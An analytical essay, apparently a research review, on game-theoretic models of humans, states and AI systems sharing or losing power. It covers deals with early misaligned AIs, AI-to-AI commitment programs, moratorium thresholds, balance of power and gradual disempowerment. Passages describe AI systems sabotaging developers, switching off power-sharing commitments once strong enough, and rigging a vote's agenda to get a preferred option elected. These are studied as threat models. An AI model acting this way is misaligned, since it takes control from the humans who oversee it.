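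The AI takes most of the risk in such a deal. Once it reveals a security flaw, it can't take the information back, while the humans have only promised to pay later. It may also forget the negotiation, and it may doubt the offer is real because developers sometimes train AI systems on invented facts. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favours deals that both sides can complete soon and verify.

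### Commitments between AI systems

Advanced AI systems might be able to bind themselves to each other in ways that people can't. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes two AIs, Alice and Bob, that choose programs to bargain for them. Each program can respond to what the other would do. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would give in. Otherwise, it would accept no less than half, and fight if the two programs disagree. Two copies of this program would split evenly, because neither could prove that the other would give in.

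The AIs would have to verify each other's programs, perhaps with tools that reveal how an AI makes decisions. According to *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, they might first make partial commitments, such as handing later decisions to a successor trained to follow certain principles. The paper doesn't assume that the AIs correctly predict each other's commitments or reach an equilibrium, so the ability to make strong commitments doesn't guarantee peace.

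The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, is working on changes to bargaining strategies that would leave every side better off, whatever strategies they started with. The changes could make conflict less harmful without favouring any side, so the sides wouldn't have to agree on what is fair. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* summarises a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues about AIs that are transparent to each other. Each AI plausibly has its own incentive to adopt a strategy that, if all of them adopt it, guarantees every side an outcome no worse than the trade it likes least. For example, if the worst trade would leave either side with 20 and a fight would leave it with 5, each would get at least 20.

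### How a leading state could show restraint

A state with much better AI than its rivals might want to assure them that it will not threaten their survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could do this. Rivals can't be sure whether the United States is restrained, meaning it doesn't want to dominate them, or aggressive. An aggressive government would make the same promises as a restrained one, because it also wants to avoid being attacked before it is ready.

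Spending money to show good intentions has the same problem. An aggressive government would gain even more than a restrained one from avoiding an early war, so it would be at least as willing to pay. A penalty for breaking the promise works only if it is at least as large as the gain from dominance. If dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive government, a penalty of 30 won't stop it from breaking its word. With a penalty above 100, it will keep its word, and rivals no longer need to know which kind of government they face. Damage to reputation is unlikely to be a large enough penalty for a state that no longer needs other countries' cooperation. Intentions can also change when a new government takes office or the present one becomes more powerful.

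Patell and Guest discuss several stronger devices, most of them speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. The United States could also build weapons that work only in response to an attack, or install a mechanism that automatically disables important American systems after an American first strike. But it might deceive the sensors, take back the chips by force or secretly build other systems without these limits.

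Partial reassurance may be enough to prevent an attack if rivals are uncertain about the threat. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get that advantage, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then use it against the rival. The overall risk is 12.5 percent. If the rival would lose 100 by being dominated and 10 by carrying out a successful preventive attack, it attacks when the risk is above 10 percent. Measures that reduce the last probability to 20 percent would lower the risk to 5 percent and prevent the attack. They would fail if the rival were certain that the United States would get a decisive advantage, because the risk would still be 20 percent.

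These devices differ in who can check them and who can undo them:

| Commitment | Who could verify it | Who could revoke it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and property rights for AIs | Anyone who can see courts enforcing them, including AIs with reliable access to the news | Legislatures and courts, or AIs strong enough to ignore them |
| Payment to an early AI through a foundation | Trustees can check the money; researchers may be able to judge the AI's conduct later | The developer before it pays, the trustees afterwards, or the AI by resuming sabotage |
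| Bargaining programs chosen by AIs | The other AI, if it can inspect the program; humans might not understand it | A developer that can still retrain or shut down the AI |
| Chips kept in another country | Inspectors can count these chips but may miss others elsewhere | The host by releasing them, or the leading state by seizing or replacing them |
| Weapons that cannot strike first | Rivals with deep access to the hardware and software | The state that built them, by changing them or building others |

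### Commitments that collide or last too long

A commitment that nobody can revoke is also dangerous. Schelling describes two people bargaining by letter, whose offers become binding when they sign them. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, and if the offers are incompatible, there is no deal. Similarly, in DiGiovanni's model, Alice might lock in a demand for 50 percent while Bob locks in a demand for 70 percent.

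Suppose two sides are dividing 100 units, and each can commit in advance to taking 70. If neither commits, they get 50 each. If one does, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. If both do, they fight and end up with 10 each. A side gains by committing if it thinks the other is less than 50 percent likely to commit, so the commitments are strategic substitutes. In the equilibrium where both sides choose at random, each commits half the time, and they fight in a quarter of cases. A more destructive fight would be less likely but still possible. If fighting left both sides with nothing, each would commit 40 percent of the time, and they would fight in 16 percent of cases.

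Committing first is an advantage, so each side has a reason to hurry and may also want to avoid hearing from the other. In Schelling's example, someone who can't receive messages can't be deterred by them, and DiGiovanni notes that an AI might close its communication channels for a similar reason. If both sides do this, neither learns the other's demand in time to adjust its own. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that early commitments could also rule out changes that would make conflict less damaging.

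Two sides can also agree too soon on a division that they later regret. Their agreement could preserve today's balance of power even if it is unjust, and people may not yet know what they would want from a future with advanced AI. But Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals are possible only while the sides share the same uncertainty, so waiting can rule them out. For example, two states that each have an even chance of leading in AI might agree that the leader will give the other a fifth of its gains. Once one of them is ahead, it has no reason to sign. An expiry date would limit the harm from a bad agreement, but the declining side might then fear the day it expires.

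### When commitment protects a mixed state

In the copying model of AI delegation, a mixed state at 40 percent is a knife-edge, because the AI share moves away from it after any disturbance. Suppose humans and AI systems agree to keep the share at 40 percent, and each unit of time they reverse a fraction k of any departure from it by transferring capabilities. The equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − 0.4) − k(x − 0.4)

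The last term has to be stronger than the drift to hold the share at the agreed 0.4. At k = 0.3, the share returns to 0.4 from every starting point. At k = 0.2, it still moves away from 0.4, but stops at about 0.28 or 0.72 instead of going to 0 or 1. So even a correction too weak to preserve the agreed division can preserve a mixed state.

A promise adds such a term only if the sides have a reason to keep it. A penalty can add one if it is always larger than what the side gaining power would get by refusing the transfer. The sides must also be able to detect violations early, and the stronger side must not be able to turn off the mechanism.

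If AI systems could turn off the effect described by the equation's last term once their share passed 60 percent, then at k = 0.3 a society pushed to 59 percent would return to 40 percent, but one pushed to 61 percent would continue toward full AI control. The commitment would make the mixed state stable against moderate shocks, but there would still be a tipping point, now at 60 percent.

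## Which coalitions could form, and what would follow them?

A commitment fails once someone who wants to end it gains the power to do so. Before sharing power, a side should therefore ask who will be able to change the new arrangement and what they will change it to. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012) presents a general model of this problem.

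In their model, a society is in one of several arrangements, such as a constitution or a club's membership list. Each arrangement determines what everyone receives in the current period and which groups, called winning coalitions, can choose the next arrangement. An arrangement is dynamically stable if the society stays in it once it gets there, even though everyone looks ahead and some coalition could change it.

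If people are patient enough and their preferences don't form cycles, an arrangement is stable exactly when no winning coalition in it prefers another stable arrangement. Because this rule defines stability in terms of other stable arrangements, one can apply it by starting with an arrangement that nobody with power wants to leave and working backward.

### The monarchy example

One of the paper's examples has a ruling elite, a middle class and three possible arrangements: absolute rule, shared rule and democracy. Under absolute rule, the elite decides everything. Under shared rule, a constitutional monarchy, the middle class is strong enough to introduce democracy. The middle class likes democracy best and absolute rule least. In this version, which uses invented numbers, the elite gets 3 per period from absolute rule, 5 from shared rule and 1 from democracy.

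Democracy is stable because the middle class has power and wants to keep it. Shared rule is unstable because the middle class would move on to democracy. The elite would like shared rule to last, but it can only have it for one period. Accepting it brings the elite 2 more than absolute rule today and 2 less in every later period, so it accepts only if

2 > 2δ/(1 − δ)

which means that its discount factor δ is below 0.5. A myopic elite accepts, and the society passes through shared rule to democracy, its only stable arrangement. A patient elite refuses, so absolute rule is stable too. Foresight adds a stable state in this example, and it also keeps the society from ever entering the mixed one.

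Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin draw two general results from their model. An arrangement can be stable because the alternatives to it are unstable, and people may refuse a reform that benefits everyone, because of what it would lead to. Absolute rule illustrates both results, since the elite would abandon it for shared rule if shared rule could last.

A new danger can therefore make a compromise possible. Suppose generals would overthrow any democracy and leave the middle class worse off than under shared rule. The middle class would then accept shared rule without pushing for democracy, so the elite could safely accept it too.

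An imperfect commitment could have the same effect. If shared rule collapses into democracy with probability q after each period, the elite accepts it when q is below (1 − δ)/δ. This limit is about 11 percent per period at δ = 0.9 and about 5 percent at δ = 0.95, so a more patient elite needs a more reliable commitment.

### Would humans refuse to share power with AI?

By analogy, humans might be the elite and AI systems the middle class. Both might gain if AI systems had a formal share of power, perhaps because AI systems would cooperate more fully. But if that share let AI systems take the rest, patient humans would refuse to grant it. A model that assumes humans are myopic would then overestimate both how far power shifts to AI and the chance of a mixed state along the way.

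The analogy's weakest assumption is that someone can refuse. The elite in the model makes one decision for everybody, but in the copying model of delegation, organisations hand over decisions one at a time and nobody votes on how many are handed over in total. Whether any group of humans could stop this depends on which coalitions are decisive, which Moon and Boudreaux try to measure.

Those who decide may also bear little of the later loss. Suppose a company gets the whole gain of 2 from sharing power with AI systems but only a tenth of the loss that follows. It accepts if its discount factor is below 0.91, whereas humanity as a whole would accept only below 0.5. A company could therefore give the future considerable weight and still accept a deal that humanity would reject.

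In the monarchy, the elite can keep absolute rule for as long as it wants, but humans who refuse to share power may still lose control to AI systems. If AI systems would take control next period whatever humans did, humans would get 3 this period by refusing or 5 by sharing, and 1 in every later period either way, so they should share however patient they are. If power would instead pass to AI systems with some fixed probability each period, humans with a discount factor of 0.9 should refuse only when that probability is below about 44 percent.

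The middle class in the example always wants democracy, but AI systems' preferences are uncertain, and developers have some influence over them. Very patient humans with the payoffs above should share power if they think AI systems are more than 50 percent likely to be content with a share. If losing control were worth −100 to humans instead of 1, they would have to be about 98 percent sure.

### Partners who might turn on each other

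In an earlier paper, *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin studied rulers who can expel each other. Any subgroup with more than half of the group's total strength can remove the rest. Members divide the benefits of power in proportion to their strength, so each wants to belong to the smallest group that won't later expel them.

Two unequal partners can't form a lasting pair, because the stronger one has more than half of their combined strength and will expel the weaker. This makes a group of three with strengths 3, 4 and 5 stable. Any two could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would then be expelled itself, so it refuses. If they were myopic, two of them would expel the third.

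If we add a leader with a strength of 10, the other three have 12 of the total of 22. They know their group will hold together, so they expel the leader. If the strongest of the three had 8 instead of 5, they would have 15 against the leader's 10, a bigger advantage than before. But the member with 8 would have more than half of their combined strength and could then expel the other two. Those two would foresee this and refuse to join, so the leader would survive.

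Middle-sized countries could face the same problem over AI. They might want to restrain the United States but fear that helping China do so would leave them dependent on China, or the reverse. The model assumes that an expelled member loses everything and that no outsider can enforce a promise, so it probably overstates this danger for countries with strong legal ties.

### Do weaker states unite against a leader?

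People who worry that one country or company will use AI to dominate the world sometimes hope that the others will unite against it. This idea has a long history in international relations, where it is known as balance-of-power theory. An explainer by Defense Priorities (2024), an American think tank, starts from the premise that states generally want to stay independent of any stronger state that might dominate them. They can balance against such a state internally, by building up their own forces, or externally, by forming alliances.

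States must give up a lot to stop a leader, and a state that stays out also benefits if others succeed, so each has a reason to free-ride. Suppose each rival would lose 100 units if the leader won, any single rival could prevent this by giving up 25, and the rivals can't agree on who should act. In the equilibrium where every rival acts with the same probability, each is indifferent between acting and staying out, which requires a 25 percent chance that nobody else will act. With two rivals, nobody acts in about 6 percent of cases. This rises to 12.5 percent with three rivals and 21 percent with ten. More potential opponents can therefore make a leader safer. The same applies to the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect to deter bids for AI dominance, if several states could carry it out.

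*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examines how often balancing has worked. Most earlier evidence came from modern Europe, so the researchers commissioned eight case studies of other international systems, covering more than 2,000 years. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) presents the cases at book length, covering Assyria, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, Rome's constitution, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas and East Asia.

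Weaker states sometimes united against a stronger one. In 853 BCE Damascus, Israel and several neighbours fought the Assyrian army at Qarqar and apparently halted its advance, but Assyria conquered Damascus and Israel in the following century. When Persia invaded Greece in 480 BCE, the alliance against it won even though only about 30 of several hundred Greek cities joined and Thebes, one of the largest, went over to the Persian side. In China, Qin made separate deals with its six rivals, whose alliances kept collapsing, and conquered them all between 230 and 221 BCE.

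In a textbook case of balancing, Pergamum and Rhodes asked Rome for help against Macedon around 200 BCE. But Rome abolished the Macedonian monarchy in 168 BCE and came to dominate the states that had invited it. A government that relied on powerful AI systems to resist a human rival might make a similar mistake, though Rome already had its own army and interests before the invitation.

Wohlforth and colleagues conclude that their evidence contradicts any theory that predicts a general tendency toward balance. Dominance by one power was common, and where it didn't occur, balancing was seldom the main reason. They attribute the failures of balancing to free-riding, domestic resistance to copying the leader's reforms, and uncertainty about which state was the real threat. Difficulty governing captured territory limited conquerors more often than balancing did. New powers from outside the region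 also ended some periods of dominance.

The difficulty of governing conquered rivals may restrain a leader less when AI is involved. Ancient empires had to find loyal officials to collect taxes and put down revolts in distant provinces. If AI systems could do this work, a leader would face one fewer major obstacle to absorbing its rivals.

One objection to applying this record comes from Levy and Thompson (2010), who argue in *Balancing on Land and at Sea* that balance-of-power theory was never meant to cover every international system. They find that European powers tended to unite against a dominant land power, which could invade them, but not against the leading sea power, which threatened their territory less and offered trade. Coalitions defeated such land powers, including Napoleon's France and, twice, Germany. On this view, others would be more likely to unite against an AI leader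 that threatens to take over their governments than against one that mostly sells them services. A leader that foresaw this would have good reason to present itself as a seller of services until it was too strong to stop.

Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a post about a review of four books, concludes that the strong versions of balance-of-power theory can't survive the evidence but that one can defend a weak version, in which states may try to balance without producing an overall balance. Walt (2026), in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*, presents foreign reactions to President Trump's threats as unsurprising. Even if he is right, such reactions are evidence that states start to balance, while Wohlforth and colleagues mainly question whether balancing succeeds.

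Foresight also makes any historical test harder. A strong state that expects others to unite against it may decide not to expand, and historians will then find neither an attempted conquest nor a coalition. Counting visible cases can therefore underestimate how well the prospect of a coalition deters expansion. But a peaceful period doesn't prove that deterrence worked, since the strong state may not have wanted to expand. For most of the period from 1300 to 1900, China was the strongest state in East Asia, and its neighbours rarely united against it. Some of them may have judged that China didn't want to conquer them.

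### When would states agree to a moratorium?

A coalition could also try to keep everyone, including its own members, from building dangerous AI. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W ranges from 0, when losing is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control of its system, both states get −C.

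A state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control, but there is no such risk if it wins after pausing. Racing against a rival that pauses improves a state's odds of winning by an amount that depends on a setting called technological uncertainty, σ. If two states are equally capable, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, and only one races, it wins about 82 percent of the time.

If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. Racing alone is worth

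0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

This is below 0.5 when C is above about 1.6, so a mutual pause can hold above that value. But if the rival is racing, a state that pauses reduces its own chance of winning from 50 to 18 percent and the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to about 12 percent, so pausing is worthwhile only if C is above about 8.9.

The model therefore gives three different predictions for equal rivals. Below 1.6, both race. Above 8.9, both pause whatever they expect of each other. In between, each wants to pause if the other does and to race if the other does, so the result depends on trust. These thresholds, worked out here from the paper's formulas, vary a good deal with the settings:

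| Equal rivals | A mutual pause can hold if C is above | Pausing is best even against a racing rival if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7), σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, a higher σ means that a lead or a burst of speed improves a state's odds less, which is a reason for restraint. They interpret the last row differently, as showing that states are more willing to pause if they doubt that anyone can build superintelligence. That interpretation doesn't fit the formulas, in which one of the two states always wins.

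When one state is ahead, the follower is harder to persuade to pause. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1 and the leader would win 90 percent of the time if both made the same choice. When C is between about 1.0 and 3.7, the leader pauses but the follower races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent. Above 3.7, both pause. Advocates of a moratorium who focus on the leading country may therefore be trying to convince the wrong government, at least if both governments see the danger in the same way.

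A pause in this model is also less restrictive than a ban, because one of the two states still gets superintelligence after a mutual pause, and gets it safely. If a moratorium meant that neither state ever built it, and each valued this no more than losing safely, then with W = 1 a state would prefer to race alone unless C were above about 5.7. The threshold would be lower if states preferred the world as it is to a world led by their rival.

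The states choose only once, so they can't consider what a pause would lead to, which matters given the result about refused reforms. With a 90 percent chance of winning, the leader prefers a mutual pause at any C, since the pause is worth 0.9 and racing alone is worth at most 0.83. But if the leader expects the follower to catch up completely during the pause, the pause is worth only 0.5, and the leader agrees to it only if C is above about 2.25. A leader might therefore accept a pause only if it preserves its lead, while the follower would want one that lets it catch up.

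Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a series of decisions could change their results, and expect that adding more states would make a moratorium harder. They also leave out verification. A state that can't tell whether its rival has paused must guess, and in the middle range of C a pessimistic guess is enough to restart the race.

It is hard to say how large governments think C is. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing warnings from researchers, a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI poses risks to humanity, and new government AI safety institutes. Some of this evidence has since weakened. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Greater fear of superintelligence also wouldn't raise C if governments became more eager to have it at the same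 rate, because C measures the cost of losing control relative to the benefit of winning.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by President Macron. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, The Next Web, 2026) lists six countries as signatories: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

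The official lists differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the same six countries and ten companies and says the statement is open to new endorsements. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the company Sakana AI. Neither the United States nor China is on either list.

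The developers promise to install mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments and companies agree to share information about serious incidents and to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. The text contains no deadlines and no call for a pause, and Stanciuc points out that it also lacks shared risk limits.

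The Paris Call is therefore weak evidence about whether states would form the coalition that Roussel and colleagues describe. The coalition in their model must include the two leading states, and both stayed out of the Paris Call. The commitments also require little of the signatories. For example, the promised outside evaluation has to be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that would refuse to slow down could sign this, so its signature is little evidence of what it would do if restraint meant losing customers.

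For the same reason, free-riding is not yet a serious problem. Google and Meta gain little over their competitors by staying out of an agreement that slows nobody down. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that Google later signed the Dumfries House Principles, along with Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. These ten principles for responsible AI development were announced in Britain in December 2026. A limit on training or deployment would be a better test of free-riding, because companies that joined would lose business to any rival that refused.

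Shared reporting could still help a later coalition. In the moratorium model, states in the middle range of C pause only if they expect their rivals to pause. Common methods for evaluating models and reporting incidents would give them a basis for that expectation, but only for the states and companies that take part.

The signers might also have some power over those who stayed out. The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines chipmakers use to make the most advanced AI chips, and Japan, which is on the Dutch list, makes other important equipment and materials. The Paris Call doesn't mention using this position to enforce anything. If the signers did use it, the leading states would have more reason to build their own supply chains, so a restriction that slowed them for a few years could leave the coalition with less influence afterwards.

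## Applying the checks to models of humans and AI sharing power

Published models of humans and AI sharing power differ in what they track and in who makes the choices. The confrontation and moratorium models have players who look ahead. In most of the other models, behavior follows habits, short-term comparisons or natural selection. Adding foresight to these models would change some of their conclusions much more than others.

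### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could permanently lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. Its model has no equations, and its state variable is human influence over the economy, culture and the state. People steer these systems partly by voting and by choosing what to buy, but the systems also serve people because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income pays for labour. As AI replaces people, this dependence disappears. The paper compares the result to oil-funded states, which can more easily ignore their citizens because they need little tax from them.

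Competition drives the change. Firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind firms that delegate to AI, and states face similar pressure from their rivals. Managers, officials, voters and consumers make the choices, and the change can happen without AI systems planning it. When people lose influence in one system, their influence in the others also weakens. For example, if a government taxes AI profits to support people who have lost their jobs, those people come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

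One of the mechanisms requires these people to have foresight, even though they can seem myopic. Kulveit and colleagues call it "anticipatory disinvestment". Firms and individuals who expect AI to take over a task stop learning how to do it, which makes the takeover more likely. In an invented example, training costs €30,000 and raises a worker's pay by €5,000 a year. A student who assumes that today's jobs will last another 20 years expects to earn an extra €100,000 and trains, while one who expects AI to take the job in five years expects only €25,000 extra and doesn't. Foresight therefore speeds up the drift in this part of the model.

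Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice the problem and coordinate to stop it, because companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and a country that gave up the benefits of AI could fall behind those that didn't. The more burdensome a protective rule is, the stronger the incentive to get around it. These pressures could keep people from acting together even if they all saw what was coming.

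### Short-sightedness or failure to act together?

An invented case separates these two explanations. Delegating decisions to AI gains an organisation 1 per period from the start, but costs it 3 per period from the tenth period after the start. Nobody can undo the choice later. A lone decision-maker who bears the whole loss compares a gain of 1/(1 − δ) with a loss of 3δ¹⁰/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. It therefore refuses if

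3δ¹⁰ > 1

which means that δ is above about 0.90. At δ = 0.8, delegating is worth 3.4 in total, so the decision-maker delegates. At δ = 0.95 it is worth −15.9, so the decision-maker refuses.

If the loss instead comes from many firms delegating together, one firm cannot avert it by refusing. A firm that refuses gives up 1 per period and saves nothing, so each firm delegates however patient it is. At δ = 0.95, each firm is better off by 20 if it delegates, whatever the others do. All of them therefore delegate, even if they foresee that each will end up 15.9 worse off than if none had.

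This result requires very few firms. If each of n firms causes an equal share of the loss, a firm that refuses reduces its own later loss by 3/n per period. With two firms, each refuses only if its discount factor is above 0.96, and with three or more, none ever refuses.

The remedies differ too. Paying managers according to long-term results might change the lone decision-maker's choice but not the firms' choices, because the firms need a rule that binds them all. A firm would vote for such a rule, a ban on delegation, only if it were patient enough to have a discount factor above 0.90. Firms with a discount factor of 0.8 would vote against the ban even if enforcement were perfect.

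An observer cannot tell just from the fact that firms delegate whether they fail to foresee the loss or foresee it but cannot avert it alone. Firms' political positions are better evidence. A firm that delegates while campaigning for a limit on every firm, including itself, probably foresees the loss and cannot avert it alone. A firm that delegates and opposes the limit may be short-sighted, or it may doubt the loss or expect others to bear it.

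Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, blames gradual disempowerment on "policy myopia", the tendency of governments to deal with visible crises and neglect slower, more serious problems. In Sahoo's account, AI systems that select information to attract attention make this tendency worse. Repeated crises then use up the money and expertise that prevention requires. Meanwhile, AI systems continue to apply values that people gave them years earlier, and people lose the ability to correct them. In Sahoo's simulations, human institutions pass the point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Procedures for contesting AI decisions and guaranteed attention for high-impact problems delay this to between 25 and 35 years but do not prevent it.

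However, Sahoo also calls the outcome a "rational equilibrium". An institution may know that preventing an economic collapse would do far more good than managing a visible crisis, and still spend its money on the crisis because that brings rewards. A better forecast would not help such an institution, so its problem is closer to that of the many firms than to myopia. Sahoo's remedies fit this interpretation because they are commitments, which a government that cared only about the present would have no reason to adopt. They include prevention budgets that governments cannot spend on crises and that only a supermajority can change, and a requirement that people make certain decisions themselves.

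### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat the public as onlookers and that the feedback in them always reinforces the drift. But workers have often resisted new technology. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded limits on AI during their 2023 strike. People can also react to what they expect. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden social break caused by the belief that a technological threshold is near. It could take the form of a conflict between people whose incomes depend on AI and people who have lost work or independence because of it. The most serious disruption could then come before the AI systems that people fear.

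Jedlička is right that a forecast of gradual disempowerment needs to account for resistance, but resistance changes the result only if it is strong enough. In the copying model, the high-AI resting point disappears only if people win back more than 9 percent of the AI side's share per unit of time. Weaker resistance would barely move that point. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, but adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals who may be better at organising.

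Timing also matters, because a strike puts pressure on an employer only while the employer needs the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI-equipped security forces to become better at stopping unrest before it grows. Workers who foresee these changes have a reason to act early, just as a declining power does. So the dispute is partly about whether people will organise while employers still need their labour. It would support Jedlička if strikes over AI won lasting limits, and Kulveit and colleagues if strikes became rarer and less successful as AI took over more work.

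### Losing the skill to take over

People who want to take decisions back from AI need the skill to make them. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model how skill, θ, changes along with the share of tasks that a person delegates to AI, p. Both range from 0 to 1:

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first equation, practice raises skill and delegation lets it decay, at a rate that depends on Δ. In the second, (1 − θ)² is a penalty for the errors a person makes when working alone, and (1 − a)² is the same penalty for an AI with skill a. People delegate more whenever the AI is currently doing better than they are, and κ measures how fast they adjust. They don't consider how delegation will affect their skill.

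The model has two attractors, full skill without delegation and full delegation without skill. Huang and Vishnoi illustrate it with a = 0.5, Δ = 2 and κ = 3. Solving the equations numerically for a person with a skill of 0.4 puts the tipping point at about 24 percent delegation. Someone who starts at 20 percent eventually masters the task and stops using the AI. Someone who starts at 30 percent benefits immediately, because the average penalty falls from 0.36 to 0.33. The penalty eventually reaches 0.25, but by then the person has no skill left, and practising alone would have reduced the penalty to 0. A better AI lowers the tipping point, so more people end up dependent.

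Foresight changes this result a great deal, because the same person receives the benefit and suffers the loss. A patient person who knew the equations would practise alone for long enough to become more skilled than the AI. Even a simple rule would help. If a person always delegates 20 percent of tasks, their skill settles at two thirds from any starting point between 0 and 1. The tipping point exists only because people adjust their delegation to short-term results.

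But patience might also favour dependence. If the AI's skill is 0.95, a fully dependent person has an average penalty of only 0.0025, so someone who finds practice slow and unpleasant may reasonably give it up. The model measures only the quality of the work. We can treat the lost skill as lost power only if we also assume that people will some day need to check the AI or do without it. Society would share the benefit of people being able to do so, but each person would have to put in the practice, which is the same problem as with the many firms.

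In the similar model by Park and colleagues, people delegate when AI is currently more capable than they are and when others delegate too. In their simulations, human capability stays above 0.80 while AI is less than 80 percent as capable as human experts, but drops to 0.59 when AI reaches 85 percent and to 0.16 at 90 percent. By the paper's comparison of test scores, GPT-4 passed 85 percent in March 2023. The threshold determines where skill ends up, not how fast it gets there, so the model doesn't imply that people should have lost their skills at that time. Test scores are also a doubtful measure of how much of a job AI can take over.

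There is some evidence that skills decay in this way. Park and colleagues cite a study in which students who had practised with GPT-4 scored 17 percent lower than others on an exam taken without it. In another study they cite, experienced doctors found 21 percent fewer precancerous growths in unassisted colonoscopies after 12 weeks of working with AI. The students' scores did not fall when the AI gave hints instead of answers, so how people use AI matters as well as how much.

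Park and colleagues propose that people do 20 percent of tasks without AI. In their simulations, this rule preserves 92 percent more capability than having no rule. But the right percentage depends on how fast people learn and forget. With the rates the paper estimates from school mathematics scores in 15 countries, its skill equation gives a long-run capability of only about 4 percent if people do 20 percent of tasks themselves, and about 70 percent if they do half. A government that adopted the 20 percent rule in every field might protect some skills and lose others.

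### Who can still decide?

Moon and Boudreaux track the power to decide. In their model, a coalition is decisive if it can settle an outcome, and a decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. They measure how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. A hypothetical committee of five humans that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, each with three members. If AI systems take two of the five seats, the number and size of the minimal coalitions stay the same but only one is entirely human, so tracking number and size alone would miss the change.

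Human agency can erode in three ways: fewer humans take part in decisions, AI systems gain a formal role, or AI systems control which options reach the people who decide. The process ends when a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Whether this is bad for humans depends on who the members are, since five humans who must all agree also form a single minimal coalition.

The end state isn't necessarily absorbing either, because a coalition that can decide everything can also decide to share power again. Whether it does depends on what it wants and what it expects to happen next, as in Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model of constitutions. The three measures contain no information about these wants or expectations, so they can show that humans are losing votes, but not whether the humans who still have votes would refuse to give up more.

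Control over the agenda is harder to detect, since humans can keep every vote and still lose. Suppose three people choose between options A, B and C by majority, in two rounds. The first person ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. An AI system sets the order of the votes to make C win. If the voters are myopic, it puts A against B first. A wins that round and then loses to C.

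Voters who look ahead can defeat this plan. They see that A would lose the final to C while B would win it, so choosing between A and B in the first round amounts to choosing between C and B. Two of the three prefer B to C, so they vote for B in the first round and B wins the final. But an AI system that expects this can put B against C first, with the winner facing A. C would beat A in the final but B would lose to A, so the first round now amounts to choosing between C and A. Two of the three prefer C, so C wins. The voters' foresight changes which order the AI system should choose, but the AI system can still get C elected. To prevent this, the voters would have to take control of the agenda themselves.

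### Models in which nobody chooses

In Chakraborty's coexistence model, society moves steadily toward higher values of a single score, which rises with safety, mutual benefit, reversibility and room for AI systems to develop, and falls with conflict. A simplified version tracks human wellbeing, AI development, governance and conflict. Chakraborty ran it from a grid of 1,225 starting points. About 52.5 percent led to coexistence, 40.5 percent to domination by AI and 7 percent to an arrangement with little benefit for anyone. These percentages depend on which starting points the grid contains, so they are not probabilities.

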